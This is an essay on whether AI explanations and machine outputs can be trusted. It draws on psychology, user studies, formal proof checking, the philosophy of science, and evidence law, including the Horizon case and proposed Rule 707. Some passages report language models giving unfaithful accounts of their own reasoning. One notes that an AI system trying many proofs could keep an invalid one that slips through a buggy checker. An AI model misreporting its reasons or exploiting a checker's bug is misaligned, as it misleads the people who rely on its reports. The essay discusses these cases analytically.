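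A doctor wants to know about causes that nobody planted, such as a line in the patient's history that the model gave too much weight. She can test for some of these without asking for an explanation. To learn whether the answer depended on that line, she can delete it and ask again in a new conversation, repeating the test several times if the answers vary. Li and colleagues themselves say that self-explanations always need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

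### People who give the wrong reasons

People also misreport the causes of what they do. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

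Another of their experiments closely resembles a hint test. People who had memorised a list of word pairs that included "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. When asked why, they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what would cause it, much as an outside observer would. On this account, people are often right about themselves, because the plausible cause is often the real one. Anthropic similarly suggested that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and language models may also often be right about themselves. Psychologists chose stockings, and AI researchers chose hints, because they expected the explanations to be wrong in those cases,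 so neither set of experiments shows how often ordinary explanations are false.

### Whether machines face a double standard

If people explain their own judgments no more faithfully than a model does, it may seem unfair to distrust the model because its explanations are unfaithful. If a hospital accepts a radiologist's account of her diagnosis even though she may be wrong about what led her to it, it seems inconsistent to reject a model's account because it may be wrong too. This is a good argument against demanding a complete and accurate account of what caused an answer, since no human expert could give one.

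Testing a model's stated reasons is not a double standard, because people also check human reasons when a lot depends on them. Medical journals require authors to declare who paid them, even if the authors believe they are impartial. To detect discrimination, researchers send employers matching job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the replies. This works like a hint test for employers. An employer who rejects an applicant for his accent, but sincerely blames the gap in his employment history, could fail a version of it. The test is easier to run on a model because a researcher can change one detail and ask the question again, and the model will not remember the first time.

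People's stated reasons are also useful even when they are inaccurate. Suppose the radiologist says she recommended a biopsy because the nodule had a jagged edge, when in fact a lawsuit last month had made her nervous. Her colleagues can still look at the edge and argue about whether it matters. They can also expect her to recommend a biopsy for the next jagged nodule, or to explain how it differs. If she takes her stated reason seriously, it will guide her later decisions, and may describe them more accurately than it described this one.

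A reason a model gives in one conversation ordinarily has no effect on what it does in the next. Li and colleagues mention, only as a possibility, that developers could train models to behave in line with their explanations, even when those explanations were initially inaccurate. That might give a model's stated reasons some influence on its later behavior.

In the meantime, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, since a reader who has checked every step of a proof can act on it, whatever led the model to write it. Checking each step isn't enough when the answer depends on weighing evidence. Every point in the model's argument may be correct, while the points on the other side are missing because of a remark the doctor made in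 passing. It would help to follow another of their suggestions and have the model set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, leaving the decision to the doctor. It would then matter much less which diagnosis the model would have chosen, or why.

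## Whether explanations help people judge, or only checks do

An explanation might help a reader decide whether to believe a model's answer even if it does not describe how the model reached that answer. Researchers test this by giving people a problem and an AI system's answer, showing some of the people an explanation as well, and recording what they decide. A useful explanation should lead people to accept more of the right answers without accepting more of the wrong ones. An increase in trust or agreement alone would not show that the explanation helped, because a persuasive but empty explanation would increase both.

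Many early studies could not show whether explanations help people judge an AI system's answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system that explained its answers. But the system alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have improved that much just by agreeing with it more often.

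Bansal and colleagues therefore chose problems on which the system was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Those with AI help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by an expert.

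People who saw only the system's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly. The system alone scored 84%, and people without help scored 82%. People who also saw an explanation scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the system's mistakes there without help.

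### A route through a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a task on which explanations did help. The 731 participants had to say which of a maze's four exits they could reach. A simulated AI system suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

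In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest maze, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route. Following a coloured line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less work than solving a maze that size. Another group received the same route in words ("left, left, up, right") and accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no route. This version contained the same information but was tedious to check against the maze.

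People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes as a general rule that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed a check in five of them, and in all five, people working with the system did better than either did alone. They judged that it did not allow a check in the other 24. In 21 of these, people working with the system did no better than the better of the two alone, and in the remaining three they did better even without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves,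 when the results were already known.

If people can check answers, even a very poor adviser is useful. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who identifies 80% of images correctly, and an AI system that identifies only 10% but whose explanations always let her tell whether it is right. She accepts its correct answers and works out the rest herself, so she is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. This works even if the explanations don't give the system's real reasons. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters much less than whether it lets people check the answer.

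Some checks can confirm an answer but cannot refute it. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit can be reached, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the exit is unreachable. If the question were which of three exits was nearest, a route to one of them would do little to answer it.

A diagnosis is harder to check than a maze. Suppose a language model says that a nodule is malignant because it has a jagged edge. A doctor can confirm that the edge is jagged, but some benign nodules have jagged edges too. A patient could not even confirm the edge. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a layperson where a doctor would notice flawed reasoning. If the doctor finds that the edge is smooth, the nodule may still be malignant, and she has to start again from the scan.

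### Experiments with language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional model, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, some with both, and some with neither.

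| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer sounds plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as Fok and Weld would predict.

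Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and most of them still got the answer wrong, although the pages were real and generally accurate.

The best format also depends on how often the system is wrong. If the rates in the table stayed the same whatever the system's accuracy, links alone would produce the most correct decisions only when the system was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, links with an explanation would do better, because people would reject fewer right answers. But if the system was right 95% of the time, people given both would decide correctly only about 77% of the time, compared with 95% if they accepted every answer.

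For this reason, Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate whenever the advice turns out to be wrong. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and doing so is reasonable even on the rare occasion when the system fails. The two acceptance rates measure how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether they were justified in relying on the system.

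Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions on purpose, and they affected only three questions, so those questions may have been easier. Still, readers can notice this kind of mistake without knowing the subject.

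In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. They made checking easier by putting two evidence documents for each claim one click away on the same screen. People used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and only 35.7% of the incorrect ones. Explanations of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty made no detectable difference compared with no explanation. Almost two thirds of people opened both documents for every claim, though those who had an explanation opened fewer. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped. People who doubted a verdict also only had to ask for more research, which is easier than finding the right answer.

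*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that analyses data and attaches citations to its claims. Each citation opens a window showing the steps and results behind the claim. People rated correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation, and appeared to rate incorrect ones as less accurate. Computer code helped people less in recognising incorrect claims, presumably because it is harder to read, like the maze route written out in words.

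The results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) are harder to fit to the rule. The researchers gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% were right. People who also saw the model's explanations accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the answers. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% without. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large.

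Fok and Weld list explanations of LSAT answers among those that do not allow a check. They could reply that the model's explanations did allow one, since everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page. But then they would seem to be deciding whether an explanation allows a check by seeing whether it helped. In a fairer test, before anyone knew the results, judges would rate how easy each explanation was to check.

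Cohen and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations when 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. Seeing the AI system's answer raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but neither explanations nor probabilities clearly improved on the answer alone. In a separate study of 27 people, adding an explanation to the answer left accuracy about the same but made people more confident.

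Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for their participants to check. When shown only the answer, participants accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these rates to 74.0% and 58.0%. When shown arguments for and against the answer, a format close to the one Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend, participants accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones.

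Palod and colleagues say that only the two-sided format improved both rates, but by their figures a summary of the model's reasoning did too, at 66.0% and 51.0%. They also conclude that the full reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were right. But people who saw it accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, and only the acceptance of right answers had risen. If that result is real, it counts against Fok and Weld, because the explanation helped people who supposedly could not check the answer. But each condition had only 25 participants, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so differences of several points may well be due to chance.

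### Mistakes that readers miss

Even a careful reader can overlook what an explanation leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults in some of a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, then showed the reasoning to 800 people. People reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases without one. Confident wording made people less likely to notice a fault. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unaltered reasoning that Park and colleagues examined.

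This is a problem for a doctor whose language model has left out the evidence against cancer. Citations may not help her either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested physicians on written dermatology cases with a model that cites its sources, and warns that citations may encourage them to rely on a diagnosis whether or not the sources support it. Every physician saw citations, so the study could not separate their effect from the effect of the advice. But these citations clearly differ from the links in Kim's experiment, because a paper about melanoma cannot settle whether this patient has it in the way that a web page can settle how many people live in Brazil.

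A different design might just make people more suspicious in general. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scholarly papers. Its 26 participants reported trusting the model 0.44 standard deviations less than they did with an ordinary interface. Lower trust is an improvement only if their trust fell more for wrong claims than for right ones.

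### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking can achieve the most in mathematics. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A coloured map is easy to check by looking along each border, but the theorem covers infinitely many maps. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them, a calculation nobody could repeat by hand.

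Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the proof of the four-color theorem were trusting a machine. They could not check the whole argument themselves, so their belief depended partly on the empirical claim that the computer had worked correctly. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept results because a genius called Simon says they are true. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer has the same form, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is. Burge, by contrast, compared a computer's result to a colleague's testimony.

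Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for that one proof. A proof checker such as Lean replaces these with a program that can check any proof written in its language. Someone writes the theorem and a proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean expands the proof into very small steps. A short program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Programmers have read the kernel's code and written independent versions of it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a similar system, so mathematicians no longer have to trust the original programs.

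The kernel applies the same test whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Even if a language model were wrong 99 times out of 100, the one proof that passed would support its theorem as well as a proof by a famous mathematician. Nobody would need to know the model's record or how it found the proof. Unlike the nodule program, the kernel doesn't need new cases to resemble old ones, because it applies the same rules to theorems about prime numbers and quantum computers.

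### Knowing that a theorem holds and understanding why

A quantum computer can answer some yes-or-no questions about a long string of bits by reading far fewer bits than an ordinary computer needs to. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that on most inputs the reduction cannot be exponential.

More exactly, it concerns polynomials of low degree whose values always lie between 0 and 1 when the inputs are bits. Unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, it must have at least one variable that substantially influences its value. The probability that a quantum computer outputs "yes" after a few reads is such a polynomial. An ordinary computer can therefore estimate this probability on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit, until the unread bits hardly affect the probability.

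In November 2026 a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

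The certificate alone was enough for someone to know that the conjecture is true, even if she could not follow any of the proof. But she could not learn from it why every such polynomial has an influential variable. The experts who understood the proof can explain why, and can look for related problems that the same method might solve. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have a certificate but, so far, little of this understanding.

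Even with a certificate, people have to trust the checker. Its kernel can contain a bug, and an AI system that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever passes might keep an invalid proof that the bug lets through. Running several independently written checkers makes this much less likely.

They also have to trust the translation of the theorem into Lean. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this could write a formal statement that looks like the conjecture but means something else, and Lean would certify a proof of the wrong statement. People need to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Given standard definitions, the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, although its proof takes 17 million. Experts who understand a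 proof would probably also notice if it proved the wrong thing.

Most claims cannot have a certificate like this because they do not follow from definitions and axioms. Lean could confirm the arithmetic behind the 16% chance of cancer after a "malignant" label, but not that the cancer rate used in it is right for this hospital, or that this patient is like the people in the validation study. Somebody still has to do a biopsy to find out whether her nodule is malignant.

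## Whether people can answer for a machine they cannot check

Scientists regularly rely on results they have neither the time nor the skill to check, whether or not a machine produced them. Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that shared research therefore rests on people's characters as well as on evidence. A physicist who builds on a colleague's measurements has to believe that the colleague is competent, careful and truthful, and that he knows the limits of his own competence. She cannot repeat the measurements, so her reasons for believing them are largely reasons for trusting him. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) quotes Hardwig's conclusion that the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

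According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), Hardwig calls this trust "blind". Koskinen thinks scientists control it more than that word suggests. They review one another's papers and document their work so that other experts can check it. But a reviewer may skim the paper and a researcher may falsify her notes, so these controls also depend on trusting people. This is trust in Baier's demanding sense, because a colleague who fakes data betrays the people who use it. Scientists also trust one another's value judgements. For example, a researcher has to decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer real effects, and everyone who uses her results depends on that decision.

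Instruments used to fit this picture easily. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers. Koskinen argues that opaque AI does not fit, and her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Scientists may depend on something they cannot check only if they can trust some person to answer for it.
2. Nobody can fully answer for an instrument unless they understand how it produces its results.
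3. Nobody understands how a trained network produces its results, including the people who built it.
4. Therefore nobody can fully answer for the network, and scientists who depend on it have nobody to trust.

She illustrates the third step with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, brightly coloured sticker that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. Why it works is not entirely clear. A scientist would probably notice if her classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she could miss a less absurd mistake, and the classifier's designers could not have warned her about it.

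### Three ways out

Koskinen considers three solutions and finds none satisfactory. One is to settle for reliability, as Durán and Formanek do. She agrees that they describe well how scientists use opaque programs. But they do not ask who is responsible for the results, so they do not answer anyone who accepts Hardwig's argument.

Another option is to accept the AI system as a kind of "quasi-agent" in the research team. Koskinen arrives at this option through Ronald Giere's view that the Hubble telescope and its staff produce knowledge together, but that only the people are agents, because only they can take the blame when something goes wrong. That works for Hubble because it is always somebody's job to know whether the equipment is working correctly. If nobody can do that job for an opaque classifier, scientists depend on it as they would on a colleague, even though it cannot take responsibility.

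The remaining option is to treat the scientist and her AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if she can respond when something goes wrong inside the system, which she cannot. Andy Clark drops the condition because people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science does not accept claims just because somebody remembers them, and that historians, for instance, do not take recollections at face value. A scientist may get an idea from anywhere, but she has to justify it in a way that other people can examine, and an opaque output may have no such justification.

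This is a good reply to Clark, but it also suggests what is wrong with step 2. A validation study is a justification that other people can examine. It can give everyone a reason to believe outputs of a certain kind, even though it doesn't show why the program gave a particular one. Similarly, nobody fully understands how lithium works, but a pharmacist can answer for the lithium she dispenses because she can answer for its purity, its dose and the trials behind it.

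Peters (2024) also rejects step 2 in *Living with Uncertainty*. He argues that developers can be epistemically responsible for systems that are opaque to them, and that explainable AI can supply public reasons for an opaque system's outputs. The first point is stronger, because explanations made after the fact also need a tested track record.

### What AlphaFold shows

Ortmann argues against Koskinen using the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids. That shape largely determines what the protein does. In *Of opaque oracles*, Ortmann argues that depending on such a system requires the system to be reliable, but doesn't require trust in someone who understands it. What matters is whether people have convincingly shown by experiment that the system is reliable in the context in question, and whether trustworthy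 researchers carried out the evaluation properly.

The best-known evaluation took place in 2020. The organisers of a regular competition gave teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of the other teams. The organisers could judge its predictions without knowing how it reached them, as long as they kept the measured structures secret and compared them fairly with each team's submission.

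Ortmann therefore keeps the trust Hardwig describes but places it in different people. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold2 has to trust that the organisers did not leak the structures, and the organisers can answer for that because they know exactly what they did. This seems to me enough to defeat step 2.

It is less clear that it deals with value judgements. Developers can easily answer for some of these. If the nodule program gives each nodule a score, its developers have to choose the score above which it prints "malignant". A lower threshold catches more cancers and causes more false alarms, and the developers can defend their choice without understanding how the program computes the score. But nobody chose to make the program worse at reading scarred lungs. The developers can answer for that weakness only once somebody has thought to test for it, so Koskinen is right to worry about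 decisions that nobody knowingly made.

### Predictions that nobody tests

Even AlphaFold's users rely mostly on untested predictions. DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories have measured. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova (2025) argues that these predictions can still be scientific knowledge. She allows that such knowledge can be opaque to everybody, and adopts Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science collectively. Hardwig had left open whether individuals or only the community can know such things, and Zakharova in effect chooses the community. But this doesn't help a biologist decide which predictions to believe.

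Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, discusses AlphaFold 3, which generates many candidate structures for each molecule and sometimes predicts a compact shape for part of a protein that has no stable shape. Its developers reduced these errors through training but could not eliminate them, so they added a procedure that ranks the candidates. It favours structures that expose more of the protein to its surroundings, as shapeless regions usually do, and penalises those in which too many atoms overlap. Another part of the program estimates how accurate the chosen structure is around each atom. The developers then tested the ranking and the estimates on proteins they had not used in training.

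A biologist can therefore use the parts of a structure with high estimates and be careful with the rest. Rathkopf concludes that people should assess the reliability of the whole workflow, which can be more reliable than the model inside it. They don't have to trace an error to its source in the network if they know enough about when errors occur to filter them out or mark them.

His other example, a weather model called SEEDS, shows that a workflow can also tolerate errors it doesn't catch. SEEDS generates many forecasts from a few conventional ones, and a typical set has 512. Its developers concede that they cannot rule out physically impossible combinations of temperature and pressure in some of these. But forecasters use the whole set to estimate probabilities, such as the chance of extreme heat, so a few impossible forecasts do little harm unless they all err in the same direction. The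 developers also corrected the set for bias and compared the resulting probabilities with past weather data they had held back for testing.

Rathkopf stresses that both workflows depend on established knowledge of proteins or of the atmosphere, and that without comparable knowledge it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow. This is also the main limit on Ortmann's argument. The argument extends naturally to the nodule program, because a biopsy can reveal whether a label was right, but less well to a program that predicts reoffending. A parole board that keeps a prisoner in jail because of his score never learns what he would have done if released. The board can learn from the prisoners it does release, but it already considered them safer.

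Climate projections for 2100 are an intermediate case. Nobody can wait until 2100 to check them, but scientists can check whether a model conserves energy and reproduces the climate of the past century. When there are neither results to check nor a good theory, as when a chatbot explains why an empire fell, Ortmann's argument gives a reader no reason to believe the output. A historian's theory about the empire is equally hard to test, but people can question the historian and make her say which documents would change her mind. In fields like this, Koskinen's demand for a person who can answer for the machine is much more reasonable.

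### When a doctor cannot wait

Testing helps a scientist who has time to look up the results, but a doctor may have to act on an output within minutes. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, argue that dependence on such systems becomes harmful when a clinician cannot critically assess an output on the spot and so is morally obliged to comply with it. On their account, she is obliged because not complying would be a moral risk she could not justify at that moment.

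Suppose a program warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends immediate antibiotics. The doctor examines him and finds nothing wrong, but laboratory results will take hours and she cannot find out what triggered the warning. If she ignores it and he dies, she will have only her own impression to justify that choice, whereas following a false warning would just give him a drug he didn't need. She therefore has to follow the warning, whatever she thinks. But she signs the prescription, so she must answer for a decision she was hardly free to make.

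According to the Validation View, she would be justified in complying if the program had passed proper tests. Pozzi and colleagues can accept this, because they are also concerned with how such dependence affects her professional standing.

But the definition may cover too much. If a laboratory reports that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, a doctor may have to treat him before anyone can confirm it, and few people would call her dependence on the laboratory harmful. One difference is that she knows how potassium results go wrong. Blood cells can burst in the sample and release potassium, for instance, so she knows when to doubt a result and ask for another sample. A hospital could give her similar knowledge of the sepsis program without showing her how it works inside. If she knew that most of its warnings about patients who had just had surgery were false, and this patient had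 just had surgery, she could give a reason for waiting at the time.

Pozzi and colleagues likewise look for a remedy in the design of the clinician's digital surroundings, which they call an "artificial epistemic niche". Training clinicians to be more critical may achieve less. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) observe that medical schools have responded to diagnostic AI by teaching students to appraise its outputs. They object that these courses extend a kind of instruction that has been shown not to improve diagnostic accuracy. They add that the AI increasingly gives its conclusion before the clinician has formed one. A hospital could reverse that order by having doctors record their own reading first, which would at least give them something to compare with the output.

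The doctor with the nodule label is better off than the one on the night shift because she can order a biopsy and wait. Her dependence would become harmful in Pozzi's sense only if something took that choice away, such as a rule against overriding the program.

### Machines as witnesses

Courts also have to decide what to believe about events they did not see. In England and the United States, they test human witnesses by cross-examination, in which a lawyer can try to show that a witness is lying, spoke unclearly, has forgotten, or did not see the events properly. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as true, because the person who made it is not there to be cross-examined.

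The legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machines create similar problems. When a program reports that a suspect's DNA is probably in a sample, the jury has to believe the program, much as it would a witness. The program can't forget or commit perjury, but its designers may have built it to mislead, as Volkswagen built software that reduced its cars' emissions only during tests. The program may also have learned to give false results, express its results ambiguously, or analyse the data badly because of a programming mistake or faulty input.

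Roth recommends giving the other side ways to test the machine. These could include disclosure before trial, access to the software so that opponents can try different inputs, and records of the machine's output in other cases. She does not think cross-examination is the remedy, because a machine cannot take an oath or show unease under questioning, and its programmer may not know why it gave this particular result. She also considers rules for how people design and operate such machines and, in some cases, testimony from the programmers.

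In a New York murder case, prosecutors used two programs to analyse a tiny amount of DNA from under the victim's fingernail. STRmix linked it to the defendant, but TrueAllele did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result, and the defendant was acquitted in 2016. If the prosecution had used only STRmix, questioning its operator might never have revealed that an equally respected program gave a different result.

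Roth mainly demands reliability, but also requires that an opponent be allowed to test it. This requirement addresses a weakness in Ortmann's argument. Ortmann relies on trustworthy evaluators, but in a trial the party offering the evidence has a strong incentive to choose a favourable evaluation.

### The Horizon convictions

In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It thought that the requirement had become impractical as computers grew more complicated, and that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts went back to a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly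 unless somebody produced evidence that it was not.

In the same year, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases linked to Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the others by statute.

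The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults properly and to disclose what it knew. The presumption made that failure much more damaging, because a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that there was none, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

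The presumption also made it easy to confuse Horizon's accuracy across all branches with its accuracy in the cases that were prosecuted. Suppose that there are 10,000 branches, that in a given year a bug creates a false shortfall in 50 of them, and that someone steals money from another 50. Horizon is right about 99.5% of all branches, but half of the branches with shortfalls have an innocent sub-postmaster. As with the "malignant" labels, the error rate is higher among the selected cases, because prosecutors picked the ones in which either a person or the computer had gone wrong.

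Horizon was not opaque in Koskinen's sense, because people had written its code and engineers could investigate its bugs. People also vouched for it, but in 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence it had relied on had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. So even when a responsible person appears in court, the defence also needs the means to show that the person is wrong.

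The presumption requires none of the three things a rule might require until the defendant has raised a doubt. It assumes reliability, and requires no person to answer for the machine and no explanation. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption from January to April 2025. It suggested treating evidence generated by software differently from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. This is sensible, since proving that every phone was working properly would slow down trials for little benefit, but the boundary will be hard to draw when phones use AI to alter photographs.

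### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses in American federal courts to use reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to a machine's output when a party offers it without an expert. According to the draft quoted by Law360, a legal news service, the rule would cover output that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", but not the output of "basic scientific instruments". A judge would have to find that the output would help the jury, rested on sufficient data, came from reliable methods, and reflected a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

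The rule requires reliability, and its last condition makes that a fairly good requirement. If lawyers in a negligence trial offered the nodule program's label for a patient with scarred lungs as evidence, the judge should not accept an average success rate of 95% as enough. But the rule doesn't require anyone to answer for the output, and it might even encourage parties not to call an expert.

The new rule drew several objections. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) complained that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of machines. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026)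 reports that the American Association for Justice found it too broad. In the same article, Maya Williams notes that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule dealt with speculative future needs.

The rule is not in force. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments, and the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) records that the committee reviewed the proposal on 7 May. According to LexVisio, it decided to gather more views, including at a small conference in autumn 2026. The committee above it took no action in June and sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer. An undated Law360 article, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

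The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks existing rules handle most AI evidence well, because experts already have to show that their tools are reliable. But his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), identifies a gap when the witness is not an expert. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin proposes to fill this gap with hearsay law. The federal hearsay rule now covers only statements made by people. If it also covered chatbots, a court could exclude the officer's testimony because nobody can cross-examine ChatGPT, without asking how often it is right. This would be much closer to requiring a speaker who can answer than to requiring reliability, as Rule 707 does.

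### Rights to an explanation in the EU

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that assessment.

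The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't understand either. But it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh her rights against the agency's.

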